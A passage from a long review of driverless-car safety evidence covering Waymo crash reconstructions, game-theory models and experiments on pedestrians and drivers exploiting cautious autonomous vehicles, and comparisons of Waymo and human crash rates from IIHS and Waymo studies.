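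One of the Interstate 5 cases involved a wrong-way driver, a situation in which RSS cannot guarantee safety. Aurora made the scene harder by placing a car in the lane beside the truck. In the simulation, the truck's long-range lidar detected the wrong-way driver far in advance, and the truck merged into the next lane in time. Early detection can therefore let a truck avoid a crash that braking alone would not prevent. But this is one example from a company with a commercial interest in the result, and Aurora states in a disclaimer that details may differ from the original crashes. A bend or a queue of traffic could also hide a wrong-way driver until much later.

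### How far to trust the replays

The most obvious weakness is that the other driver never reacts. Scanlon's team called this assumption conservative because drivers often brake before a collision. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) supports this, finding that drivers in the real crashes it analyses typically brake harder as the impact approaches. It also finds that two existing programs for generating crash scenes wrongly make the other vehicle accelerate into the conflict.

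But a late reaction can also make things worse. In one Chandler replay, the software avoided a head-on crash by braking so that the oncoming car passed in front of it. If the oncoming driver had braked in panic, their car might have stopped across the lane. Fixed paths probably make most of the replays harder for the software and a few easier.

The replays also leave out most of the surrounding traffic, which the police files seldom described. A simulated car that brakes hard for a red-light runner therefore cannot be hit by a distracted driver behind it. The 2022 study acknowledged that other traffic could leave less room to escape and cause secondary crashes. Waymo knew how to model this, having simulated other drivers' reactions where needed, including those of drivers following behind, in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020).

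Errors in the reconstructions matter most in the late left turns. A car travelling at 20 metres a second (45 mph) and braking at 8.3 m/s² could stop just short of a turning vehicle. If the other driver had turned a quarter of a second later, the car would have been 5 metres closer before it could brake, and would have hit the vehicle at about 20 mph. Police evidence can rarely establish the timing that precisely. Scanlon and his colleagues simulated one version of each crash, except that they tried several timings for traffic lights when these were uncertain. They conceded that some avoided crashes were close calls and that some of the crashes that became less severe might have turned out better under slightly different conditions.

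They replied that 20 of the 32 avoided crashes never became emergencies, so moderate errors would probably not change those results. This argument is persuasive for the pedestrian crashes but weaker for those at junctions. Delays and sensor faults in the car add more uncertainty. The 2022 study tested delays severely by assuming slow processing in every part of the system at once, but it did not simulate outright failures.

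Academic groups face the same shortage of evidence. *TRACE* (2026) uses a language model to infer the vehicles' paths from NHTSA crash reports, then rebuilds the scenes in CARLA, an open simulator. It criticises earlier tools for placing crashes on simplified roads that did not match the real ones. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) questions whether simulations built from such reports are realistic enough to support any safety claim. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) also keeps the other vehicle on a fixed path, but it measures how close each run came to a crash. This is more informative than a count of crashes avoided because it distinguishes narrow escapes from comfortable ones.

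A company that tests its own product could also pick easy cases. Waymo has a strong defence, because its team started from every fatal crash in one city over ten years and hired outsiders to reconstruct them. The filters still removed 35 of the 107 crashes, and all the remaining ones with recorded conditions happened on dry roads. Few cars of that period had automatic emergency braking, so today's human drivers would be harder to beat. The results are good evidence about moderate-speed streets in Chandler, but much weaker evidence about wet freeways or crowded city centres.

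Waymo has also replaced the software that the first study tested, which was the version intended for its driverless service in February 2021. Updates do not always help. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), which describes a set of more than 13,000 test scenarios, one new release braked earlier and had more simulated collisions than the release before it. The comparison with the reference model showed only one extra collision, because the model entered conflicts the same way the new release did. Such a benchmark can therefore miss a fault in how the car enters a conflict. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) rejects relying on simulation alone, or on road driving alone, to decide whether a car is ready.

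Even careful use of police files can't show how the people in the Chandler crashes would have behaved around a driverless car, because they were dealing with other human drivers. Some may have turned because they misjudged a speeding car, and would have had no trouble with one that kept to the limit. Others might have misread a driverless car's intentions.

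## Experiments on how people behave around driverless cars

People may treat a driverless car differently from one with a human driver, and the best-known prediction is that they will take advantage of it. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Adam Millard-Ball (2016) imagined a 2050 in which driverless cars are the norm and Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix are gridlocked. Pedestrians cross wherever they like and children play basketball in the street because everyone knows the cars will stop.

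In Millard-Ball's account, pedestrians are rational and "gain an incentive to act unpredictably", since stepping into the road may be enough to slow a cautious car. If he is right, erratic behaviour is partly a response to the cars and will get worse as fleets grow. He also thought this disadvantage in city traffic could hamper the cars' adoption, according to UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time.

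### The game of chicken, with numbers

In the original game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A car and a pedestrian who reach a crossing together face a similar choice. An economics blog post, *Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken* (2019), gives these payoffs, with the pedestrian's first:

| | Car goes | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −5, −3 | 3, 1 |
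| Pedestrian waits | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. This game has two. In one, the car goes and the pedestrian waits. She would get −5 instead of 1 by going, and the car would get 0 instead of 3 by stopping. In the other, the pedestrian goes and the car stops. The payoffs don't determine which one happens, so people rely on traffic lights, zebra crossings and the habit of looking both ways.

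If the pedestrian knows that the car will stop, only the right-hand column applies. She gets 3 by going and nothing by waiting, so she always goes.

If q is the chance that the car keeps going, stepping out earns the pedestrian 3 − 8q on average and waiting earns her q, so she should step out whenever q is below one third. Real pedestrians are more cautious than that, because being run over is far worse than −5. If the −5 becomes −1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.3 per cent, so she has to be very sure that the car will stop. NHTSA's roadside observers saw 4.5 per cent of drivers handling a device, and if one in fifteen of those failed to stop, that would be enough to keep her on the kerb. Bad drivers are part of what makes pedestrians careful today, and driverless cars remove that deterrent.

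The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that pedestrians also need to know which cars are driverless. If all cars looked alike and 2 per cent of human drivers would fail to stop, then with the harsher payoff, pedestrians would step out freely only once driverless cars made up about 85 per cent of traffic. But Waymo's cars have conspicuous roof sensors, so anyone wanting to exploit one can already identify it.

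In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) modelled a cyclist meeting a car at a zebra crossing. In their model, the cyclist yields to a human driver about 94 per cent of the time but always rides across in front of a driverless car, which always stops. Collisions became rarer in the simulations as the share of driverless cars rose, even though cyclists yielded less often.

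Michieli and Badia then added a fine of 15 points for crossing out of turn and raised the value of waiting from 3 points to 15. With both changes, the cyclist gave way. The fine alone would not have been enough, because it reduced the value of riding in front of a stopped driverless car from 20 points to 5, which was still more than the original 3 points for waiting.

### Whether the car needs a credible threat

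In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) extend the game over time in a version called sequential chicken. The car and the pedestrian approach the same point over a series of turns, and on each turn both choose at the same moment whether to go slow or fast. Each pair of choices leads to a smaller game nearer the crossing point, so the researchers can solve the last turns first and work backwards. The best strategy for both sides is partly random, and the chance of yielding rises as they get closer. The game ends once one side slows and the other doesn't.

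The result is that both sides must keep some chance of never yielding, and therefore of colliding. A one-turn example shows why. Suppose each side loses one second by yielding and counts a collision as a loss of 100 seconds. If the car pressed on less than 1 per cent of the time, the pedestrian would do better by always pressing on. In the balanced solution, each presses on 1 per cent of the time, and they collide once in 10,000 meetings. If a collision counts as a loss of a million seconds, or nearly 12 days, each presses on once in a million meetings.

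No company could tell a regulator that its cars hit people on purpose, however rarely. Jason Thompson and Gemma Read, in *How humans and animals might ruin the autonomous vehicle utopia* (2019), raised the idea of deliberate collisions and dismissed it as legally and morally unacceptable. The game also leaves out much of what real cars can do, since neither side can stop completely, steer away or signal. Fox and his co-authors proposed adding other signals to make collisions less likely, and suggested possibly fitting the cars with small water pistols.

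A car that sprayed pedestrians with a water pistol would penalize them with a frequent nuisance instead of a rare disaster. Coming uncomfortably close to them might have the same effect, but mild penalties have to be common to deter anyone. If a near miss bothers a pedestrian as much as a three-second delay, and yielding still delays them by one second, the car would have to keep going without yielding a third of the time.

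Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the sequential game with a real vehicle, a small one-seater called OpenPodcar2. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed in front of it 20 times. For safety, the car travelled at no more than 0.2 metres a second, less than half a mile an hour, and the volunteers had to step on every floor tile, which slowed them to a similar speed. The software chose "fast" or "slow" every half second. The researchers had hidden pedestrians from the car's obstacle-avoidance system, so a passenger held down a switch that cut the power when released.

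The volunteers yielded more often as they got closer, much as the model predicts. When the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first 57 per cent of the time. That figure is poor evidence of which side dominates, because the experimenter started the car closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which tended to even out the results.

The model fitted best when it treated a collision as being as bad for the pedestrian as a three-second delay, although the car's own software used a value of 100 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding an invasion of their personal space as well as a collision. Nobody may have been afraid of the car, because it was slow and a person was ready to stop it. The passenger had to make three emergency stops, and the volunteers involved all said that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been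 less aggressive without the safety switch.

Those three stops are a small but direct example of people exploiting a guarantee. But the experiment didn't compare the car with one that always yields, so it can't show that occasionally refusing to yield prevents deadlock.

### Traffic as tacit bargaining

Chater, Misyak and colleagues (2019), in *Negotiating the traffic*, think drivers are more cooperative than the game of chicken assumes, where each side takes whatever it can get. In their example, set in a country that drives on the left, a car has to pull into the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction while another car approaches. If the approaching driver indicates left towards a side road next to the obstruction, the signal seems to claim the space the first driver needs. If there is a driveway before the side road, the same signal means the approaching car will turn off early and leave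 the space free. A flash of headlights can likewise mean either "after you" or "I'm coming".

Chater and colleagues propose that when two drivers must settle who goes first, each asks what they would agree if they could stop and discuss it, and then acts on that imagined agreement. They call this virtual bargaining. Prediction alone does not settle who goes first, because each driver's forecast depends on the other's, and so on without end. Fixed rules also fail, because situations vary too much.

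If a car is sure to stop, the pedestrian always goes first in the game of chicken, whereas in virtual bargaining she goes when both sides would accept that it is her turn. She might therefore wait for a car that has already let five people cross. Customs about whose turn it is vary from place to place. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes Romans crossing calmly through the scooters on one street while tourists hesitate and then dash.

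Chater and colleagues thought that slow progress in teaching machines to bargain could be the decisive limit on autonomous vehicles. They saw three ways around the problem: handing difficult encounters to a human driver, building distinctive pods that behave so simply that people adapt to them, or giving the vehicles their own space. They doubted that the first would work in cities, because such encounters happen constantly and a distracted passenger could not take over in time. Waymo has taken a fourth approach, using recognisable cars that drive in ordinary traffic.

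*Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (Kalantari, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people follow the Nash equilibrium. The researchers connected a driving simulator to a room-sized pedestrian simulator, so that a real driver and a real pedestrian met on the same virtual street. Each of the 32 pairs did 40 trials, half at a zebra crossing and half at an unmarked one, with the car three to seven seconds away. The researchers told both people to imagine that they were late for an important meeting but still wanted to stay safe.

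The pairs behaved very differently, and the equilibrium described their behaviour badly. A model of people with limited reasoning, who sample a few possible outcomes and guess what the other will do, reduced the prediction error by 70 per cent at zebra crossings and 67 per cent at unmarked ones. Some of that improvement probably came from the payoffs, because this model also took account of who had the right of way. The drivers were human, so the study describes the habits people would bring to their first encounter with a driverless car.

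### Pedestrians and the hidden driver

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) disguised a driver as a car seat to find out what pedestrians do when a car seems to have no driver. They made the costume from wire mesh, papier-mâché and an ordinary seat cover, with see-through fabric around the head. The driver steered from the bottom of the wheel. The researchers fitted a Volkswagen e-Golf with dummy sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car", and drove it around the Stanford campus.

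The trial took place at a car park exit, where pedestrians have the right of way, and a traffic circle popular with cyclists. It involved 67 people over three days in 2015. A coordinator radioed the driver so that the car would reach the exit just as someone was about to cross. On the first day the driver was cautious. On the second, he approached faster, stopped later and briefly started moving again after stopping, to imitate faults in detecting pedestrians.

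In an experiment by Rothenbücher and colleagues, pedestrians reported seeing no driver but mostly crossed smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. The researchers had expected trouble at the moment when a pedestrian would normally make eye contact with the driver.

In these simple encounters, people seemed to manage without eye contact as long as the car's movements made sense. This weakens Rodney Brooks's argument that a car will struggle because it cannot return a glance. Eye contact may also be less common than Brooks supposed. Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) note in *On face value* that some studies of ordinary traffic find it important, while others find little of it.

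Later studies used the same disguise elsewhere. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, by Li, Currano and colleagues, tested it on 130 people in the Netherlands and found that pedestrians changed their behaviour around the car, for example by looking at it for longer, apparently out of curiosity. *I, AV*, by Large, Hallewell and colleagues (2023), reports that some pedestrians in Nottingham gestured to the car or thanked it, although they could see nobody inside.

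The 2025 Nottingham paper also describes less friendly reactions from earlier field studies. In one, pedestrians played with the car to test its sensors, and in another, people behaved aggressively towards it or deliberately annoyed it. Other pedestrians became more cautious. Some felt less safe than usual and changed their route to cross behind the vehicle. These responses vary too much to support a prediction that everyone will step out more boldly.

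Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Ghost driver*, reported that the disguise convinced more than 80 per cent of participants in the first trials, so some of those who crossed calmly may have thought it was an ordinary car. More importantly, passers-by typically met the car only once and had not learned that it would always yield. The studies are good evidence about first encounters, but they don't test Millard-Ball's prediction about how people behave after hundreds of encounters.

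### Human drivers around automated cars

Drivers have a stronger motive than pedestrians to test a cautious car, because a crash would harm them less. Suppose a driver deciding whether to pull out in front of one has the same payoffs as the pedestrian, except that a crash has a payoff of −50 instead of −1,000. She should go if she is about 94 per cent sure that the other car will give way, whereas the pedestrian needed to be 99.7 per cent sure. On this reasoning, cutting in by drivers should become common before stepping out by pedestrians. The isolated reports of drivers pulling out in front of Teslas in 2017 fit that order but are too few to confirm it.

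Experiments have mostly tested less extreme behaviour. In *Analysis of Driver Behavior in Mixed Autonomous and Non-autonomous Traffic Flows*, Liu and Boyle had 32 people in a driving simulator follow a lead car through junctions without traffic lights. In half the conditions, automated cars crossed the same junctions. The automated cars did not significantly affect how closely drivers kept to the lead car's path in turns. Speed and the order of the turns mattered more. Drivers made narrower left turns and wider right turns than the lead car.

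Drivers stayed on course in dense automated traffic, which is mildly reassuring about confusion. The result has little bearing on whether drivers would exploit automated cars, because the researchers told them not to stop and to keep 50 to 200 feet behind the lead car. The researchers also arranged the other cars so that nobody who followed the instructions could hit one.

Liu and Boyle also cite a 2019 experiment by Rahmati and colleagues, who found that drivers behaved measurably differently when following an automated car instead of a human-driven one, and tended to feel more comfortable behind the automated car. This could be good or bad for safety, because a car that brakes smoothly is easier to follow, but a comfortable driver may leave less room or look away for longer. If drivers respond to the label "automated" as well as to how the car drives, then marking the cars clearly would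 change the behaviour that engineers are trying to predict.

### Teasing and habit on real streets

In the clearest case of people exploiting driverless cars' caution on real streets, the Los Angeles Times reported in 2018 that people were teasing Waymo's cars. Vandals can take advantage of the same caution. In June 2025, people at protests in Los Angeles set several Waymo cars on fire, and the company suspended service in part of the city. A driverless car surrounded by a crowd cannot drive away without endangering somebody, so it stays where it is. Better prediction would help only if the software recognised the crowd early enough for the car to take another street.

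Waymo's taxi service has still grown in the San Francisco Bay Area, where residents have seen its cars for years. The company probably couldn't run the service there if most pedestrians had learned to step out in front of the cars at will. This counts against the strongest version of Millard-Ball's prediction for small fleets.

Waymo's experience in the Bay Area is weaker evidence about large driverless fleets than about small ones. Its cars are a tiny share of the vehicles there, whereas Millard-Ball was describing a city where most cars are driverless. A pedestrian who steps in front of a Waymo on a four-lane street still has to cross three lanes of mostly human-driven traffic, where the risk that a driver won't stop remains a deterrent. As the share of driverless cars rises, more crossings will involve only cars that are certain to stop.

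People may also carry habits over between driverless and human-driven cars. Someone who has learned that driverless cars stop may step out in front of a human driver who doesn't. Thompson and Read were building simulations of such mixed traffic, and reported that inconsistencies between the two kinds of car could lead to more crashes during the transition.

Familiarity could therefore make people either more or less likely to step out in front of driverless cars. Curiosity and teasing should fade once the cars are ordinary, while a habit of taking priority would take time to form and might then last. A short experiment picks up the curiosity and teasing but ends before the habit can form. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to film the same crossings over several years and compare how often people step out in front of driverless and human-driven cars.

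### Driving more assertively

Companies have responded by making the cars less deferential, as Google did early on at four-way stops. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo's cars had become noticeably more assertive. A Waymo manager told the paper that the company needed the change to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic.

A driverless car can be assertive without threatening anyone. It can keep a steady speed while a pedestrian without priority is still on the kerb, and brake if she steps out. To cross first, she has to walk in front of a moving car, which most people dislike even if they expect it to stop. A determined prankster could still do it, because the car will always brake. Assertive driving is therefore more likely to discourage casual opportunists than people who set out to make the car stop.

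The effect of inching forward seems to depend heavily on when the car does it. At a four-way stop, other drivers understand it to mean that the car is taking its turn. At the Stanford crosswalk, where pedestrians had the legal right to go first, a small forward movement after a stop disrupted an otherwise smooth crossing because the car had already appeared to give way. People find a car that appears to give way and then moves harder to deal with than one that never appears to give way.

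There is little firm evidence on whether bolder driving is safer. Waymo's overall injury-crash figures combine miles from before and after the change in driving style, so they don't isolate its effect. Bolder driving could prevent some collisions, for example by avoiding needless stops that surprise the driver behind, but cause others when a pedestrian expects the car to wait. The OpenPodcar2 research comes closest to testing assertiveness directly, but results at less than half a mile an hour are a poor guide to a car travelling at 25 mph.

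### Lights and faces on the outside

Another option is for the car to signal what it is about to do. Ford and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested this with a light bar at the top of a van's windscreen, according to Business Insider. Vice reported that the van, which had a hidden driver, covered about 1,800 miles over 150 hours in Virginia.

Large and colleagues compared three displays on a car in their 2025 Nottingham study: a human face, a car symbol and an abstract design based on parts of a face. They also drove the car with no display. They filmed 520 pedestrians and got 64 survey responses. People rated the face and the car symbol best for clarity, confidence and trust, and the abstract design worst. The face drew significantly more and longer glances and was the overall favourite. Longer glances may not be safer, because a pedestrian looking at a face on one car is not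 checking for others.

Many people reported that they still relied on the car's movement to decide when to cross, but they also wanted future driverless cars to communicate explicitly. *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) draws on a field study with a hidden driver to question whether explicit signals are necessary. Pedestrians in such studies often fail to notice the displays. Survey preferences are therefore weak evidence that a display would change how people cross.

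The wording matters too, because a sign reading "cross now" could send someone into the path of another vehicle. Large and colleagues point out that the British Highway Code tells drivers not to wave pedestrians across. Most designers therefore prefer a message about the car itself, such as "I am stopping". Even this could encourage pedestrians to exploit the car, because in the game of chicken they stay on the kerb when they doubt it will stop, and a reliable signal removes that doubt. A company that wants both clear communication and steady progress would need the display to show just as reliably when the car will keep going.

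## Crash records of driverless fleets

Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles among real drivers and pedestrians, and federal rules require the company to report its crashes. If other people's mistakes keep the crash rate from falling below a certain level, that limit should be visible in these records.

The most thorough independent analysis, a July 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, found that Waymo's cars operating without a driver had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. A crash is police-reportable if it is serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. The figure includes crashes regardless of who caused them, so it reflects both Waymo's own good driving and its ability to cope with other people's driving.

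### What companies have to report

Since 2014, California has required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report any crash that causes damage, however slight. In 2021, NHTSA introduced a national rule, the Standing General Order. It applies when the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash, and at first it covered almost any physical contact. In June 2025, NHTSA added minimum damage thresholds closer to those for police reports.

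Human drivers report far fewer of their crashes than driverless car companies do. Most only have to tell the police about a crash that injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. More than half of American crashes in 2019 went unreported, including about a third of those with injuries. The companies are more likely to report every crash they have to, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), because failing to do so would put their business at risk. A simple count of reports would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

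Companies filed 1,692 records between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates. For example, Cruise and its owner General Motors each had to report the same crashes. Teoh's team reduced the records to 977 incidents. They then removed 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not crashes, such as a parking gate's arm touching a car. They also removed two with incomplete descriptions, which left 736.

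### Making the two sides comparable

The researchers read the company's written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They could not rely on repair cost or towing, because a light knock to an exposed sensor can be expensive to repair and can stop a driverless car from continuing. They always counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but usually did not count a complaint of pain if the person then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

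They classed 80 crashes as reportable, 79 as possibly reportable and 577 as not reportable. They counted the possibly reportable crashes as reportable, which works against the driverless cars. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68 per cent of the reportable crashes, 42 per cent of the possibly reportable ones and 16 per cent of the rest.

Waymo accounted for 89 of the 159 remaining crashes, and 64 of those 89 happened in driverless operation. For human drivers, the researchers used police-reported crashes from the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and mileage from federal statistics. Waymo supplied its own mileage.

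Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years, so the researchers excluded freeway crashes and miles from the human data. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would have made the human drivers look safer. The result therefore applies only to ordinary streets. Waymo has since begun driving on freeways, and its researchers have published human crash rates for comparison in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025).

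### The crash rate, worked through

The study counts each vehicle involved in a crash. A collision between two human drivers adds two to the human total because the mileage figure includes both cars' miles.

Waymo had 64 crashes in 49.96 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 901,525 in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower, a ratio of 0.32 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes.

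| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin figure means very little, because one fewer crash would have put Waymo 48 per cent below the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

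San Francisco's smaller gain of 35 per cent in the IIHS comparison is probably an underestimate. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, but Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. In Waymo's own benchmark, which gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most, the human rate in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with IIHS's 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes, but the figure would still be about 4.6 without it. Against Waymo's benchmark, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any Waymo city, at 90 per cent, but that result depends heavily on an adjustment that Waymo's researchers helped to devise.

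Waymo's overall crash rate in the IIHS study fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. The 2023 rate is based on only 16 crashes, so the fall could be due to chance.

### Crashes that other people caused

Teoh and his co-authors judged that the Waymo was the primary contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes, might have been in another 5, and was not in the other 54. The Waymo was stationary in 28 of the 64.

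Other people's conduct therefore causes at least 84 per cent of the crashes Waymo still has. That share would rise for any car that stopped making mistakes of its own, so it does not by itself support the view that people must change first. The rate of crashes caused by other people is more informative.

IIHS's figures allow a rough estimate, which IIHS did not make itself, of how often human drivers are in crashes that somebody else mainly caused. Human drivers had 2.82 two-vehicle crashes per million miles. If one driver mainly caused each crash, drivers were in 1.41 crashes per million miles that the other driver mainly caused. Human drivers also had 0.63 crashes per million miles involving three or more vehicles. If two in three of the drivers in those crashes were not the main cause, that adds 0.42, for a total of 1.83 per million miles.

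| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else was the main cause | 1.83 | 1.08 | −41% |
| All other crashes | 2.23 | 0.20 | −91% |
| Total | 4.06 | 1.28 | −68% |

On this estimate, a car that never caused a crash but was as exposed to bad drivers as everyone else would have 55 per cent fewer crashes than the average human driver. Waymo's reduction was larger, and about a quarter of it came from avoiding crashes that other people would have caused.

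The judgement about who contributed to a crash is the weakest part of this calculation, because the companies wrote the accounts. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to identify which vehicle had hit the other from the same kind of reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. The model identified this correctly in only 7 of them, even though its instructions were to ignore fault. Human readers may be less influenced by a company's wording, but they relied on the same accounts.

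Crash types depend less on such judgements. These are the main ones in the IIHS study, and some of the categories overlap.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle hit it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
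| Side or angle crash | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The first two rows cover two-vehicle crashes. The human rates are identical because every such crash has one striking and one struck vehicle. Waymo's rate of hitting another vehicle from behind was 91 per cent lower than the human rate, a clear difference even with only two crashes.

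Waymo vehicles were hit from behind 13 times, about 40 per cent fewer than the 22 or so expected at the human rate. The confidence interval just includes a ratio of 1 between the two rates, so there may be no real difference.

Waymo's cars had 0.46 side and angle crashes per million miles, 61 per cent fewer than human drivers. This is less impressive than it looks, because a car that never caused such a crash would still have about half the human rate, or 0.59. Waymo's rate is only 22 per cent below that, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

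Other drivers hit early autonomous test cars from behind about twice as often as conventional cars, according to Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*. Goodall's *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* found that such collisions made up 73 per cent of test-car crashes and that their rate had not visibly changed since 2015. Both studies used Californian reports, which included very minor bumps, and most of the cars were development vehicles.

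### Waymo's longer record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own staff, covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. According to Jang's summary, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

Waymo now applies the same method to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. The company concentrates on crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, which mostly avoids having to judge which crashes are police-reportable. It increases the count of human drivers' injury crashes to allow for the 32 per cent that people don't report. The table gives the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance.

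| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following on from an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

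The junction figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars cope with other people's mistakes. A fleet that never caused a junction crash would still have been in about 200 caused by others. Waymo's fleet was in 15, which is about 93 per cent fewer even if other drivers caused all of them. This agrees with the Chandler simulations, in which the software avoided most of the junction crashes that someone else started.

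The reduction is larger than IIHS's 61 per cent, probably in part because IIHS also counted crashes with only property damage. A car that brakes early may still collide, but too slowly to hurt anyone. The two studies also group crashes differently and use different benchmarks.

The cyclist figures are also reassuring. IIHS had found a slightly higher rate than for human drivers, but based this on only three crashes. Over five times the distance, Waymo had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

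The results for rear-end crashes are much less encouraging. Human drivers would be the ones struck in about 85 of the 169 expected crashes. Waymo does not publish the split for its 88, but in the IIHS study other drivers caused 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end collisions. If the same share applies here, other drivers ran into Waymos in about 76 of the 88 crashes, which is only 10 per cent below the human figure and could easily be due to chance. The airbag figures are similar, with about 29 such crashes against an expected 28. The 40 per cent reduction that IIHS found may therefore not extend to more serious rear-end crashes.

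Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. Their rate is the closest measure in the data of the crashes that other road users' conduct makes unavoidable. That rate is low, however, at about one injury crash for every 3 million miles. If Waymo had no other injury crashes, its overall rate would be more than 90 per cent below the human one.

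### Why other drivers might hit a Waymo less often

A Waymo might avoid crashes caused by other people's errors by braking earlier, stopping more smoothly, driving more slowly or operating in safer places. The evidence is much stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

Earlier braking has the best support, mostly from the Chandler replays, in which the software often avoided a crash without any emergency manoeuvre. Real crashes also hint at it. Jang compared reports from all American driverless operators with a national sample of police-reported crashes, matching vehicles by their position in each kind of crash. In sideswipes, 65 per cent of the driverless cars were stationary at impact, compared with 6 per cent of the human-driven cars. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42 and 5 per cent. Driverless cars would show this pattern if they often stopped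 when a conflict developed and the other driver hit them anyway, but it could also mean that they spend more time stopped in awkward places.

Smoother stops might explain why driverless cars have fewer rear-end collisions, but the test of this is weak. Jang checked whether driverless cars brake abruptly and cause other drivers to run into them. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were stationary at impact 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven cars. Jang took this as a sign that abrupt braking was not distorting the results. But a car that brakes suddenly may be hit while still slowing down, and driverless cars were more often moving at impact, so the figures don't rule out some harm from hard braking.

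None of these studies isolates the effect of speed. Waymo's software keeps its cars within the speed limit, which gives them more time to react and makes any impact less severe. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare the cars with human drivers who also kept to the limit on the same streets, but public mileage data do not identify those drivers.

Waymo has partly tested the effect of location by weighting its human benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most. The reductions remain large after this adjustment, but it doesn't account for the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages. This may understate Waymo's advantage, since crash rates are generally higher late at night and 41 per cent of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent for human drivers.

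### Slow streets, empty cars and drunk drivers

One of several objections to the comparison is that Waymo drives on easy roads. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. In the IIHS study, 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. About 20 per cent of the human drivers' crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had no crashes.

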